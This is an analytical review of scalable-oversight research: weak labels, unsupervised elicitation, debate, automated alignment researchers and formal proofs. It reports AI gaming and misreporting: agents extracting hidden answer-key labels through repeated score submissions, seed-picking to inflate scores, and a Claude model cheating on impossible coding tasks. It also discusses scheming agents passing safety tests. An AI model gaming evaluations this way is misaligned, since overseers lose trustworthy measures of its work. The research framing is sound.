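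Researchers can measure this overlap only where the answers do not depend on expert opinion.

### Does success carry over to harder tasks?

Some methods that work today exploit weaknesses that better models may not have. Participants in the preliminary experiment caught errors by getting GPT-3.5 to contradict itself. As Recchia and colleagues point out, this would fail against a model whose wrong answers were consistent with each other, or one that was good at deceiving its questioner.

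Researchers can partly test whether a method scales by trying it with stronger models, harder questions and more knowledgeable supervisors while they still have the answers. All three have to vary, however. Recchia and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which models judged debates between other models. More capable judges did better, and more capable debaters did not make the judges do worse. But the difficulty of the questions stayed the same, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

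No experiment of this kind can cover the last step, from the hardest questions with a reliable key to questions without one.

### When better labellers run out

Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, acknowledged this limit in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In sandwiching, he said, researchers pay for better labels from people who know more about the task than the experiment's participants. He concluded that such evaluations are "not going to scale", because at some point there will be nobody better qualified to hire. He favoured other tests, such as planting known flaws in a model's answers. He was describing a future problem, since he thought at the time that people could usually still tell whether a chatbot's response was good.

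His point follows from the definition of a superhuman task, which leaves the sandwich without a reliable top layer.

### The case for relative results

Bowman and colleagues wanted the design to let researchers practise oversight while experts could still catch the mistakes, and learn which methods deserve more work. They never intended it to score oversight on superhuman tasks. On this defence, a score of 78% need not predict anything about a future model, as long as a method that outperforms others now would still outperform them when nobody has the answers.

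For that to hold, errors in the key must not favour one method over another. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and the key is wrong on a share $e$ of them. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the true accuracies of two methods, $s_A$ and $s_B$ their scores against the key, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ their accuracies on the questions where the key is wrong. Then

$$s_A - s_B = (a_A - a_B) - 2e\,(r_A - r_B).$$

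The measured gap equals the true gap if both methods avoid the experts' mistakes equally often. But a better oversight method should avoid more of those mistakes, so errors in the key tend to count against it. If the key is wrong on 10% of questions, and method A is right on 80% of those while method B is right on 30%, the formula subtracts ten points from A's lead, so a true lead of six points is measured as a deficit of four.

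It also follows that, apart from sampling error, a measured lead of more than $2e$ must be real, and the same limit holds for questions with more options. On MMLU, participants with the model scored almost ten points higher than the model alone. That lead would be real under any pattern of errors in the key, as long as fewer than about 5% of the key's answers were wrong.

The ranking must also stay the same when supervisors are misled rather than ignorant. Suppose one rule is to accept every answer from the model, and another is to overrule the model whenever the supervisor feels confident. The model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, and non-experts feel confident on 40% of questions, where they are right 95% of the time. Overruling the model then gives 80% accuracy, ten points better than accepting everything. If experts on a superhuman task feel confident equally often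 but are right on only 60% of those questions, overruling the model gives 66% accuracy, four points worse than accepting everything.

The evidence on whether relative results carry over is mixed. Recchia and colleagues found in their preliminary experiment that seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. They report that an earlier study found the same pattern with weak language models as judges, so that result carried over from models to people. But the central comparison by Bowman and colleagues did not carry over to other subjects. People with a model did better than the model alone on MMLU but worse on law, medicine and Lojban, all of which had answer keys.

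A stronger test would rank the same methods with school-leavers, undergraduates and doctoral students as supervisors, and check whether the ranking at each level predicts the ranking at the next. Supervisors at some levels should be confidently wrong as well as uninformed, and the answer key should come from experiments or proofs rather than from another group of experts. If the ranking stayed the same at every level, we would have some reason to trust the top method a little beyond the last level with known answers.

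## Training without expert labels on the hardest items

If expert labels on the hardest items contain systematic errors, a developer can try to train without those labels. The model can supply its own labels, experts can label only easier items, or each expert can answer a narrower question within their own field. All three approaches have worked in experiments, but mostly on data where the answer key and common opinion agree.

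### Labels that fit together

A pretrained language model may be able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones before anyone has trained it to report the difference. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to bring out this ability with internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The score of a labelled dataset $D$ is

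$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) \;-\; I(D).$$

For the first term, the model predicts each label $y_i$ given all the other labelled items. The sum is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises. For example, if "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labelled "true", the model will assign a high probability to the same label for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Giving every item the same label would also make the labels predictable, so $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both labelled "true". The constant $\alpha$, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

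Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, usually eight.
2. It picks an item and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. It looks for contradictions, tries the consistent labels for each contradictory pair and keeps the ones with the highest score.
4. It accepts the changes if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has fallen by $d$, it accepts them with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks during the search, so setbacks become less and less acceptable.

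The model then trains on the finished labels. Wen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 models on four tasks:

| Task | Source of the answer key | Trained on gold or human labels | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | Known solutions, with steps checked by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | The benchmark's own key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
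| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | Majority vote of four people | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | What the authors reported | 80.5% | 79.7% |

On Alpaca, ICM predicted majority opinion better than a comparison model trained on one person's label per item. The other three comparison models were trained on gold labels. The Alpaca result does not show that ICM was right where the majority was wrong, because the answer key would have counted that as an error.

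The blog task comes closest to a superhuman task, since the answer key did not depend on anyone's judgement and the model did better than people. Five experienced readers and writers were right on 60% of test pairs, but their labels for the 48 training pairs were right only 53.8% of the time, barely above chance. ICM was therefore compared with labels that carried almost no information, rather than labels that are mostly right but consistently wrong on one kind of item.

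Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies, and then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A Claude 4 Opus reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The ICM-based assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. Because the judge was also a Claude model, its scores may have favoured preferences it shared with the model that made the labels.

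Human labels still had an advantage on some of the hardest tests. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but one based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM can only bring out what a model has already learned, so leaving out human labels also loses anything the model could have learned from them. In a test designed to make ICM fail, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

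A follow-up suggests that part of ICM's success came from showing the model what the task looked like. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many gold-labelled examples. They found that unsupervised methods roughly matched gold labels with about 2,000 training items, as in the original study, but did worse than gold labels with about 30,000. They think larger training runs probably teach the model something new. They also warn that leakage, in which information about the answers reaches a model unintentionally, might explain some of ICM's performance on TruthfulQA.

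### Training only on easier items

A developer who wants to teach the model something new can train it on items that experts label reliably and hope that what it learns carries over to harder items, which is called easy-to-hard generalization. This approach avoids wrong labels but leaves the training data without the harder items, which are the ones the developer needs help with.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easier chess puzzles, with correct solutions as labels. Puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them, and the training puzzles were rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300. The trained models did better than untrained ones on the test puzzles as a whole, and often on those rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse.

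On the language tasks, the researchers rated an item as harder if only larger models consistently got it right. Allowing harder items into the training set generally raised accuracy, even with the same number of examples and all labels correct. Correct labels on easy items therefore did not fully substitute for correct labels on hard ones, though large models trained on easy items often performed well.

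Later studies disagree about how far the lesson carries. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that one reason was the use of human judgements of difficulty. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers item } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

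Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the item's difficulty. The researchers sorted each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups and less as the gap in difficulty grew. Across large gaps, it sometimes left the model worse than before.

A developer's situation differs somewhat from these experiments, because the developer would choose items that are easy for *people* to label. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, had little to do with how hard items were for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between difficulty for models and answer length on one set of maths problems, and many were near zero or negative. Items that experts find easy may therefore include many that are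 hard for models, so training on them would cover a wider range of difficulty than in the ten-group experiment. This could help explain why some earlier studies found that easy data worked almost as well as hard data.

Two other recent experiments give mixed evidence on training with easier problems. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on maths problems from the hardest two of five difficulty levels did better on a balanced test than models trained on easier levels. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on short planning problems improved performance on longer ones for every method except ordinary fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. But the gains almost vanished, or turned into losses, when the same procedure appeared in a different form. A longer plan may need only more of the same steps, whereas a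 research question beyond expert ability may need a different kind of reasoning.

### Asking experts only about their own field

Some questions are too hard for any single expert because they span several fields. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may still be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such answers to estimate a model's accuracy.

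For a question with $K$ options, the method assumes one expert per option. It picks an expert at random and asks whether that expert's option is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one option. Picking at random makes every wrong option equally likely to be ruled out. If experts could choose which option to rule out, they might pick only the least plausible ones, which the model would avoid anyway.

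Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $q$ the share of ruled-out options that it avoids. When the model is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of $K-1$ wrong options, so it avoids the ruled-out one with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$. This gives

$$q = A + (1-A)\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad A = (K-1)q - (K-2).$$

With four options, the model's estimated accuracy is $A = 3q - 2$, where $q$ is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option. If it picks that option on 10% of questions, $q$ is 0.9 and $A$ is 70%. This is consistent, because a model that is wrong on 30% of questions should pick the ruled-out option on a third of those, or 10% of all questions.

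A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the estimate needs more labels. Matching the precision of $n$ ordinary labels takes

$$\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n$$

rule-outs. For four options and 70% accuracy, 400 ordinary labels are worth about 1,540 rule-outs. When there are only two options, as when chemists mark an answer correct or incorrect, ruling one out is the same as choosing the other, and the method has no advantage.

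Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on several benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, a model scored 78.0% on the full key. Rule-outs alone gave an average estimate of 75.7%, and combining them with some ordinary labels gave 78.0%. On medical exam questions, rule-outs alone gave 90.6%, compared with 92.7% from the full key. The researchers also used rule-outs to choose between automatically designed systems of AI agents, and the chosen systems did better than standard hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

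However, they generated all the rule-outs from known answers, so no expert took part and no rule-out was wrong. They leave biased and uncertain expert answers to future work. To see where a mistake would enter the formula, suppose experts make 1,000 rule-outs on four-option questions and 50 of them rule out the true answer. On the other 950 questions, the model is right 70% of the time and picks the ruled-out option 95 times.

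| | Model avoids the experts' mistake | Model always shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Times it picks the ruled-out option | 145 | 95 |
| Estimated accuracy | 56.5% | 71.5% |
| True accuracy | 71.5% | 66.5% |

The better model appears 15 points worse than the other, although it is 5 points better. With ordinary labels, 50 wrong answers in 1,000 would have lowered its score by only 5 points. The penalty here is three times as large because the formula multiplies errors in $q$ by $K-1$.

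Asking experts for a single yes or no should reduce the mistakes they make outside their field, but not mistakes that are standard within it.

### When truth is not the most prominent pattern

Unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods both depend on the model applying the right concept to the hard items. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the follow-up to ICM, tested whether this happens under less favourable conditions. The study used both prompts with model-generated labels and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Some probes learned without labels, and another learned from true and false statements about which of two numbers was larger.

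They first added distracting features to pairs of maths solutions, one correct and one incorrect. In one version, the prompt included an answer attributed to a professor, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

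On LIAR, a collection of political statements, the prompt specified factual correctness, but nearly all methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On news-site comments, most methods meant to detect sexually explicit content tracked general toxicity at least as closely. The methods followed whichever feature was more prominent to the model, even when the prompt specified the other one.

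A second problem is that a developer without labels can't balance the training data. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, most of them safe and a few malicious. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used this training set exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons avoided the imbalance because it never used this data. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance did not always hurt. On maths problems, two unsupervised probes did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right.

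The third test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths, with 50% meaning that scores varied equally on both. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. On a superhuman task, such a method could give confident labels to questions that the model cannot answer, with no sign that those labels are doubtful.

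Ensembling gave some protection. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either by reversing any probe that disagreed with the group on more than half of the items or by giving more weight to probes that did well on easy items. On LIAR, ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the model's activations were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. But neither probes trained on a mix of labelled easy items and unlabelled hard items nor ensembles worked reliably across the tests. An ensemble helps when its probes pick up different features, but if most of them follow the same wrong feature, voting strengthens that feature's influence.

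The study tested prompting and probes, but not fine-tuning or ICM itself. Its self-generated labels came from a method that uses less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier tests. Fine-tuned models might do better, though ICM also favors whatever pattern makes the labels most predictable.

### Expert opinion without expert labels

Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may be more prominent to a model than truth. To predict what people write, a model has to learn what they believe, and beliefs that textbooks repeat will be easy to predict. The professor in the maths experiment was right only half the time, so any method that followed the professor's answers quickly lost accuracy. Real experts are right far more often, so labels that followed their opinions would look accurate on every item with a known answer and fail only where the experts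 are wrong.

ICM's score shows how such labels could win. Suppose that a collection contains 100 answers in chemistry, 5 of which concern the misunderstood reaction, and that the model learned the same false account as the chemists. If every label matches the chemists' opinion, the model might predict each one with a probability of 0.95. If the 5 labels are true instead, it might give each of them only 0.4, even after seeing the other four. The sums in the first term are then

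$$100 \log 0.95 \approx -5.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 95 \log 0.95 + 5 \log 0.4 \approx -9.5.$$

Both sets of labels are internally consistent, but the chemists' labels score higher, so ICM would restore the mistake even though no chemist had labelled anything. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this more generally by showing that ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling all optimise, exactly or approximately, the joint likelihood of a model's outputs. This objective favours outputs with the shortest description under the pretrained model, and a widely repeated false belief may have a shorter description than the truth.

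Easy-to-hard training has a related weakness, because labels on easy items fit both the direct translator and the human simulator from *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Leaving out the hard items is still better than training on them, since it removes the wrong labels that would reward the human simulator.

The Alpaca result shows that a model can reconstruct human opinion without human labels. A developer may want this for helpfulness, but on the chemistry questions it would bring back the problem the developer had tried to avoid.

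There is some evidence against this worry. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and ICM still reached 90.9%, so it did not simply repeat popular beliefs. But experts already know that those beliefs are false and have often written about it, so expert opinion agrees with the truth here. ICM also did far better than human judges on the blog task, but the judges' near-random training labels suggest that they had no firm shared belief for ICM to copy.

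A closer test would use questions that experts confidently got wrong until an experiment showed the right answer, and a model trained only on text from before that experiment. If ICM recovered the right answer, the model would have learned something from the evidence that its human sources had missed. If ICM confidently returned the old consensus, leaving out the experts' labels would have made no difference.

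## Supervising models more capable than their supervisors

Some developers hope to train models beyond human ability in rounds, with each model helping to supervise the next. The plan combines most of the methods described so far. It also makes wrong expert labels more harmful, because every round builds on a model approved in the previous round.

### One round of the plan

| Step | Does it need labels beyond expert ability? |
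|---|---|
| 1. People or the current model label a large collection of tasks | No, these labels may be unreliable |
| 2. Engineers correct the labels with a trusted set | Yes, for the trusted set |
| 3. They train a stronger model on the corrected labels | Not for the training itself, but yes for choosing settings and a stopping point |
| 4. They validate the new model on tasks it has not seen | Yes, for the answer key |
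| 5. The new model becomes the supervisor, and the next round starts with harder tasks | Not directly, but this step relies on the result of step 4 |

In the invented dataset used earlier, experts correctly label 98% of ordinary items but only 10% of misjudged ones, which make up 20% of the dataset. Suppose step 3 produces two candidate models that are both right on every ordinary item. Model A is also right on 50% of the misjudged items, and model B on 10%. In the second round, the tasks are harder and the share of misjudged items doubles to 40%.

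| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First round, true accuracy | 90% | 82% |
| First round, score against expert labels | 88.4% | 94.8% |
| Second round, true accuracy | 80% | 64% |
| Second round, score against expert labels | 78.8% | 91.6% |

The developer keeps model B because it scores higher, although model A is more accurate. Model B then labels the tasks for the second round, where its true accuracy is only 64%. Its score against the experts falls by only three points, which the engineers could easily attribute to harder tasks. Model B also disagrees with the experts on only 18% of misjudged items, compared with 34% for the original weak labels, so the engineers have less reason to be suspicious.

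### Errors in automated safety research

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a version of this plan in which the task is safety research itself. Human researchers and copies of Agent N study how to make Agent N+1 safe and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, Agent N+1 goes into use and helps to assess Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessments could be convincing but badly wrong even if the agents do not sabotage the work.

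Researchers cannot safely test how a powerful model behaves when it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much these substitutes reveal. That judgement is a fuzzy task as defined earlier, because it has no clear criteria and human opinions about it are systematically flawed.

Combining the evidence is another such task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 is not scheming but all rest on the same theory of how models behave. For a rough calculation, suppose each paper reports one test, the prior chance of scheming is 20%, a safe agent always passes, and a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. If the papers share a flaw that makes a scheming agent pass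 either all ten tests or none, ten passes reduce it only to about 11%.

Scientists have often corrected shared errors by testing them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them abandon the idea. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

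Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in automated research may be harder to spot:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for example, and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make related errors.
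- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may struggle to see how the results depend on one another.
- Safety arguments for very advanced systems may use concepts that people cannot follow.

These reasons are plausible, but they are mostly predictions. As Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. These include Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat, which occurred in 45% of runs of impossible coding tasks.

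The argument from human approval also needs a qualification, because training can make research more reliable even as reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that 20% of research reports contain an error that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 5% contain one that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers then miss errors in 6.5% of reports. If training removes 90% of the easily caught errors, reviewers miss errors in only 4.7% of reports, but the share of errors they catch falls from three-quarters to a third. Training does harm if it also produces more hard-to-catch errors, which could happen if convincing mistakes earn approval. Reviewers might also wrongly conclude that hardly any errors remain, because they now find them in 2.3% of reports, down from 18.5%.

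As noted earlier, differences between experts and models can expose errors when the two answer a question separately, because different mistakes lead to different answers. But an expert who only reviews the model's finished work may not notice an unfamiliar mistake.

### Generalization that nobody can score

Developers could instead train agents on research tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, as in easy-to-hard training. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it can then design good new ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure whether this has worked without a way to score the new tests. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has only learned to predict the results of flawed tests. They see two possible solutions: a theory good enough to predict how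 models generalize, or a better method of judging the hard task.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes testing a model on held-out proxies (substitute measures not used in its training) as well as on held-out examples. For instance, a developer who trained a model on one honesty test would check it on several others. This should reveal whether the model has learned only the quirks of the first test, but it cannot detect a flaw that all the tests share.

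### Agents that optimise PGR

Some safety research does have a score, such as the PGR that Wen and colleagues used Claude agents to improve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method, which had reached 0.97 on a chat task, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice the human result.

The researchers needed true labels to train the strong ceiling and score the agents' submissions, and answer keys to find out which methods carried over to mathematics and coding.

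The scores let the agents recover some of the true labels. On a task with two labels, an agent could change its prediction for one item, submit everything again, and tell which label was right by whether the score rose or fell. Agents used this method to extract the labels of the five items they were least sure about. One agent also tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

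If experts had supplied the answer key for a task beyond their ability, someone could have learned their answer to each item, including the wrong answers, by flipping one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed.

Anthropic hopes that methods found on problems with a clear score could help train agents to judge research that is harder to score. The methods would have to carry over to tasks without known answers, where nobody can measure their success. These methods do not always carry over even when answers are known, as the earlier failures on coding and on Claude Sonnet 4 showed.

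*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applied the approach to ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the faults, including in models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. Each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it in response to results, so the comparison favours the agents. The study also covered only faults that people already knew how to recognise and measure.

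### Debate with a judge who is sometimes wrong

Debate is a way of judging work that is too hard to judge directly. Two strong models argue over a claim, one defending it and the other attacking it. They break the dispute down until it depends on questions simple enough for a human judge. Many versions of debate assume that the judge answers these questions correctly, apart from random errors. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 proposal assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody has to know which ones.

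The proposal gives Bob an extra power. He picks a set of questions on which he may replace the judge's answers with his own. Let $R(x)=1$ if question $x$ is in the set, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the questions come. The set must be small enough that

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl(R(x)=1\bigr) \le \varepsilon.$$

If the assumption about the judge holds, Bob can choose exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and correct them. So if Alice can win no matter which set of questions Bob chooses, she can also win before a judge who makes no mistakes. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins if and only if her claim has an argument that survives errors on any set of this size.

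Suppose Alice claims that a new drug can be made by a certain method, and her only argument depends on the reaction that chemists misunderstand. Bob can defeat her by overturning the judge's answers about the reaction. If Alice can also support the claim with measurements that don't involve the reaction, Bob has to overturn the judge's answers about those too, which may take him over his limit.

Bob cannot list every possible question. The proposal is therefore to freeze a copy of him at the start and ask the copy whether to overturn each answer. Developers can draw questions from $\mu$ to check that the copy does not overturn too many answers. The guarantee is less certain for real debaters, who may be unable to describe exactly which questions the judge gets wrong.

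The choice of $\mu$ matters because debaters do not ask typical questions. Suppose ε is 1% and questions about the misunderstood reaction make up 0.5% of those chemists ordinarily receive. If Alice learns that the judge is easy to mislead about the reaction, such questions might make up 60% of those asked in debates.

- If $\mu$ describes ordinary questions, Bob's 1% covers the whole reaction, and he can overturn every answer about it. Alice cannot win with a false claim that depends on the reaction, but she cannot win with a true one either.
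- If $\mu$ describes the questions in debates, Bob can overturn only 1% of them, while the judge may be wrong on most of the 60%. The assumption fails, and Alice can win with false claims.

Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In either case, they have to assume that the judge's error rate is below ε.

A critic doubted that anyone could verify ε without true answers. The reply was that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by paying for a larger team with more expertise and time. If they also know $\mu$, they can use those answers to estimate ε. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. The reply described this second option as not very good.

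Neither option fully answers the objection. A better-resourced team reveals only the errors that more expertise and time can correct. Adjusting ε for usefulness shows how much error the method can tolerate, which may be less than the judge's actual error. If debates stop being useful when ε exceeds 2% and the chemists are wrong on 5% of the questions, the developer will set ε just below 2% and have no guarantee. But the protocol would still improve on one that assumes no systematic errors.

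The critic also pointed out that Alice would lose on some true claims unless she could prove them without the judge. For example, whether a particular computer program will ever stop running may depend only on facts about that program. These are a tiny fraction of all facts about programs, so Bob could overturn every relevant answer.

### Planted flaws and adversarial tests

In the talk where he rejected sandwiching as a long-term test, Leike favoured tests that do not need a better-qualified expert. In one, a person deliberately inserts a flaw into a model's answer, and developers check how often a reviewer prefers the original. Nobody has to know how good the original was, because the altered version is most likely worse. In adversarial tests, developers train a model to insert flaws that are as subtle and serious as possible.

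Leike warned that the results depend heavily on which flaws people plant, and that natural ones are hard to produce. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of planted flaws. If 30% of real flaws are of kinds nobody plants, and reviewers catch only 10% of those, they catch 66% of real flaws overall.

When experts share a false belief, the test can penalize reviewers for being right. A chemist who tries to insert a flaw into an account of the misunderstood reaction may instead replace a false statement with a true one, and a reviewer who prefers the true version will lose marks. An adversarial model might have learned the true account, but its trainers still have to decide whether it has made the answer worse.

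### Observed outcomes

Some questions have answers that anyone can observe. Engineers can run a program, and chemists can try a reaction. In the breast-screening study described earlier, biopsies confirmed cancers that radiologists had missed. These checks can expose a mistake even if every expert shares it.

Tests cover only what someone has tried, so code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Some outcomes are also too dangerous to wait for. Leike gives the example of whether an agent's actions will harm someone, which he would not want to find out by letting the agent act.

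Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on research whose results appeared after its training data ended. The developers know the answers and the model does not, so they can check whether it judges open questions well. This is a good test of judgement on problems that people have since solved. It provides less evidence about problems that remain unsolved, which may be hard in ways the solved ones were not.

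### Formal proof

In mathematics, people can write a proof in the programming language Lean and have a computer check every step, so whether the proof passes does not depend on what experts believe. A large OpenAI release in October 2026 included some results with Lean proofs and some without.

OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

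Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how quickly errors came to light. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three manuscripts and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The proof checker Lean would reject a proof that depended on a sign error, so such an error can survive only in an argument that nobody has formalised or in a paper that differs from its Lean version.

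These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher, since probably few of the papers have been read carefully yet. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable. More than half of the proofs had no Lean check, however, and he worried that some of these might contain serious errors. OpenAI also acknowledged that unformalised results could contain errors.

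OpenAI misjudged an unformalised proof in February 2026, when it published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct but accepted that one it had been confident in was wrong. Expert review can therefore catch at least some errors in research-level mathematics.

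A Lean check shows that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. If the formal version of a problem about positive whole numbers accidentally allows zero, a valid proof may answer a much easier question. Epoch AI used AI to write formal statements for 18 of the 68 problems in one collection and warned that these might contain errors.

The formal proof may also differ from the published one. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the formal proof, written in Lean, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but it doesn't validate the argument in the paper.

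Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. All the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) had Lean proofs, but experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting ones used existing ideas without properly citing them.

Formal proof greatly reduces what experts have to judge, because they can read a statement of a few lines instead of checking a proof of hundreds of pages. Proof can also correct a belief that a whole profession shares. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, so if the disproof holds, most experts would have given it the wrong gold label. But questions such as whether a model is honest have no agreed formal statement to prove.

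### When judging is easier than producing

Leike's main reason for optimism is that people can often judge work they could not have produced, which he thinks is especially true of safety research. Developers would only have to supervise an automated researcher slightly better than people, rather than a vastly superior model, and that researcher could then help supervise the next one. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

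Experts may be unable to judge answers reliably even when judging is easier than producing them. Suppose chemists can design a working synthesis for 10% of target molecules and can tell a working proposal from a faulty one 60% of the time. Judging is easier for them than designing, but their labels are only slightly more accurate than coin flips.

AI help might close some of this gap. In an experiment Leike described from his time at OpenAI, a model learned to point out bugs that people had planted in code. It missed far fewer of them than before, but people who used it to judge real solutions did not become significantly more accurate.

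In the other experiment, researchers trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. One model wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems, another wrote wrong solutions that looked convincing, and a small model learned to tell them apart. As training progressed, people who had 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging them. When a model was trained only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. This is encouraging evidence that developers can make a model's work easier to judge, but the training required the correct answers, and the model writing correct solutions performed well below the level it could reach if its work didn't have to be checkable.

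Some of OpenAI's mathematical solutions can be hard for experts to read. Infobae cites a mathematician whose colleague could not understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has also withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern physics, while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is convincing.

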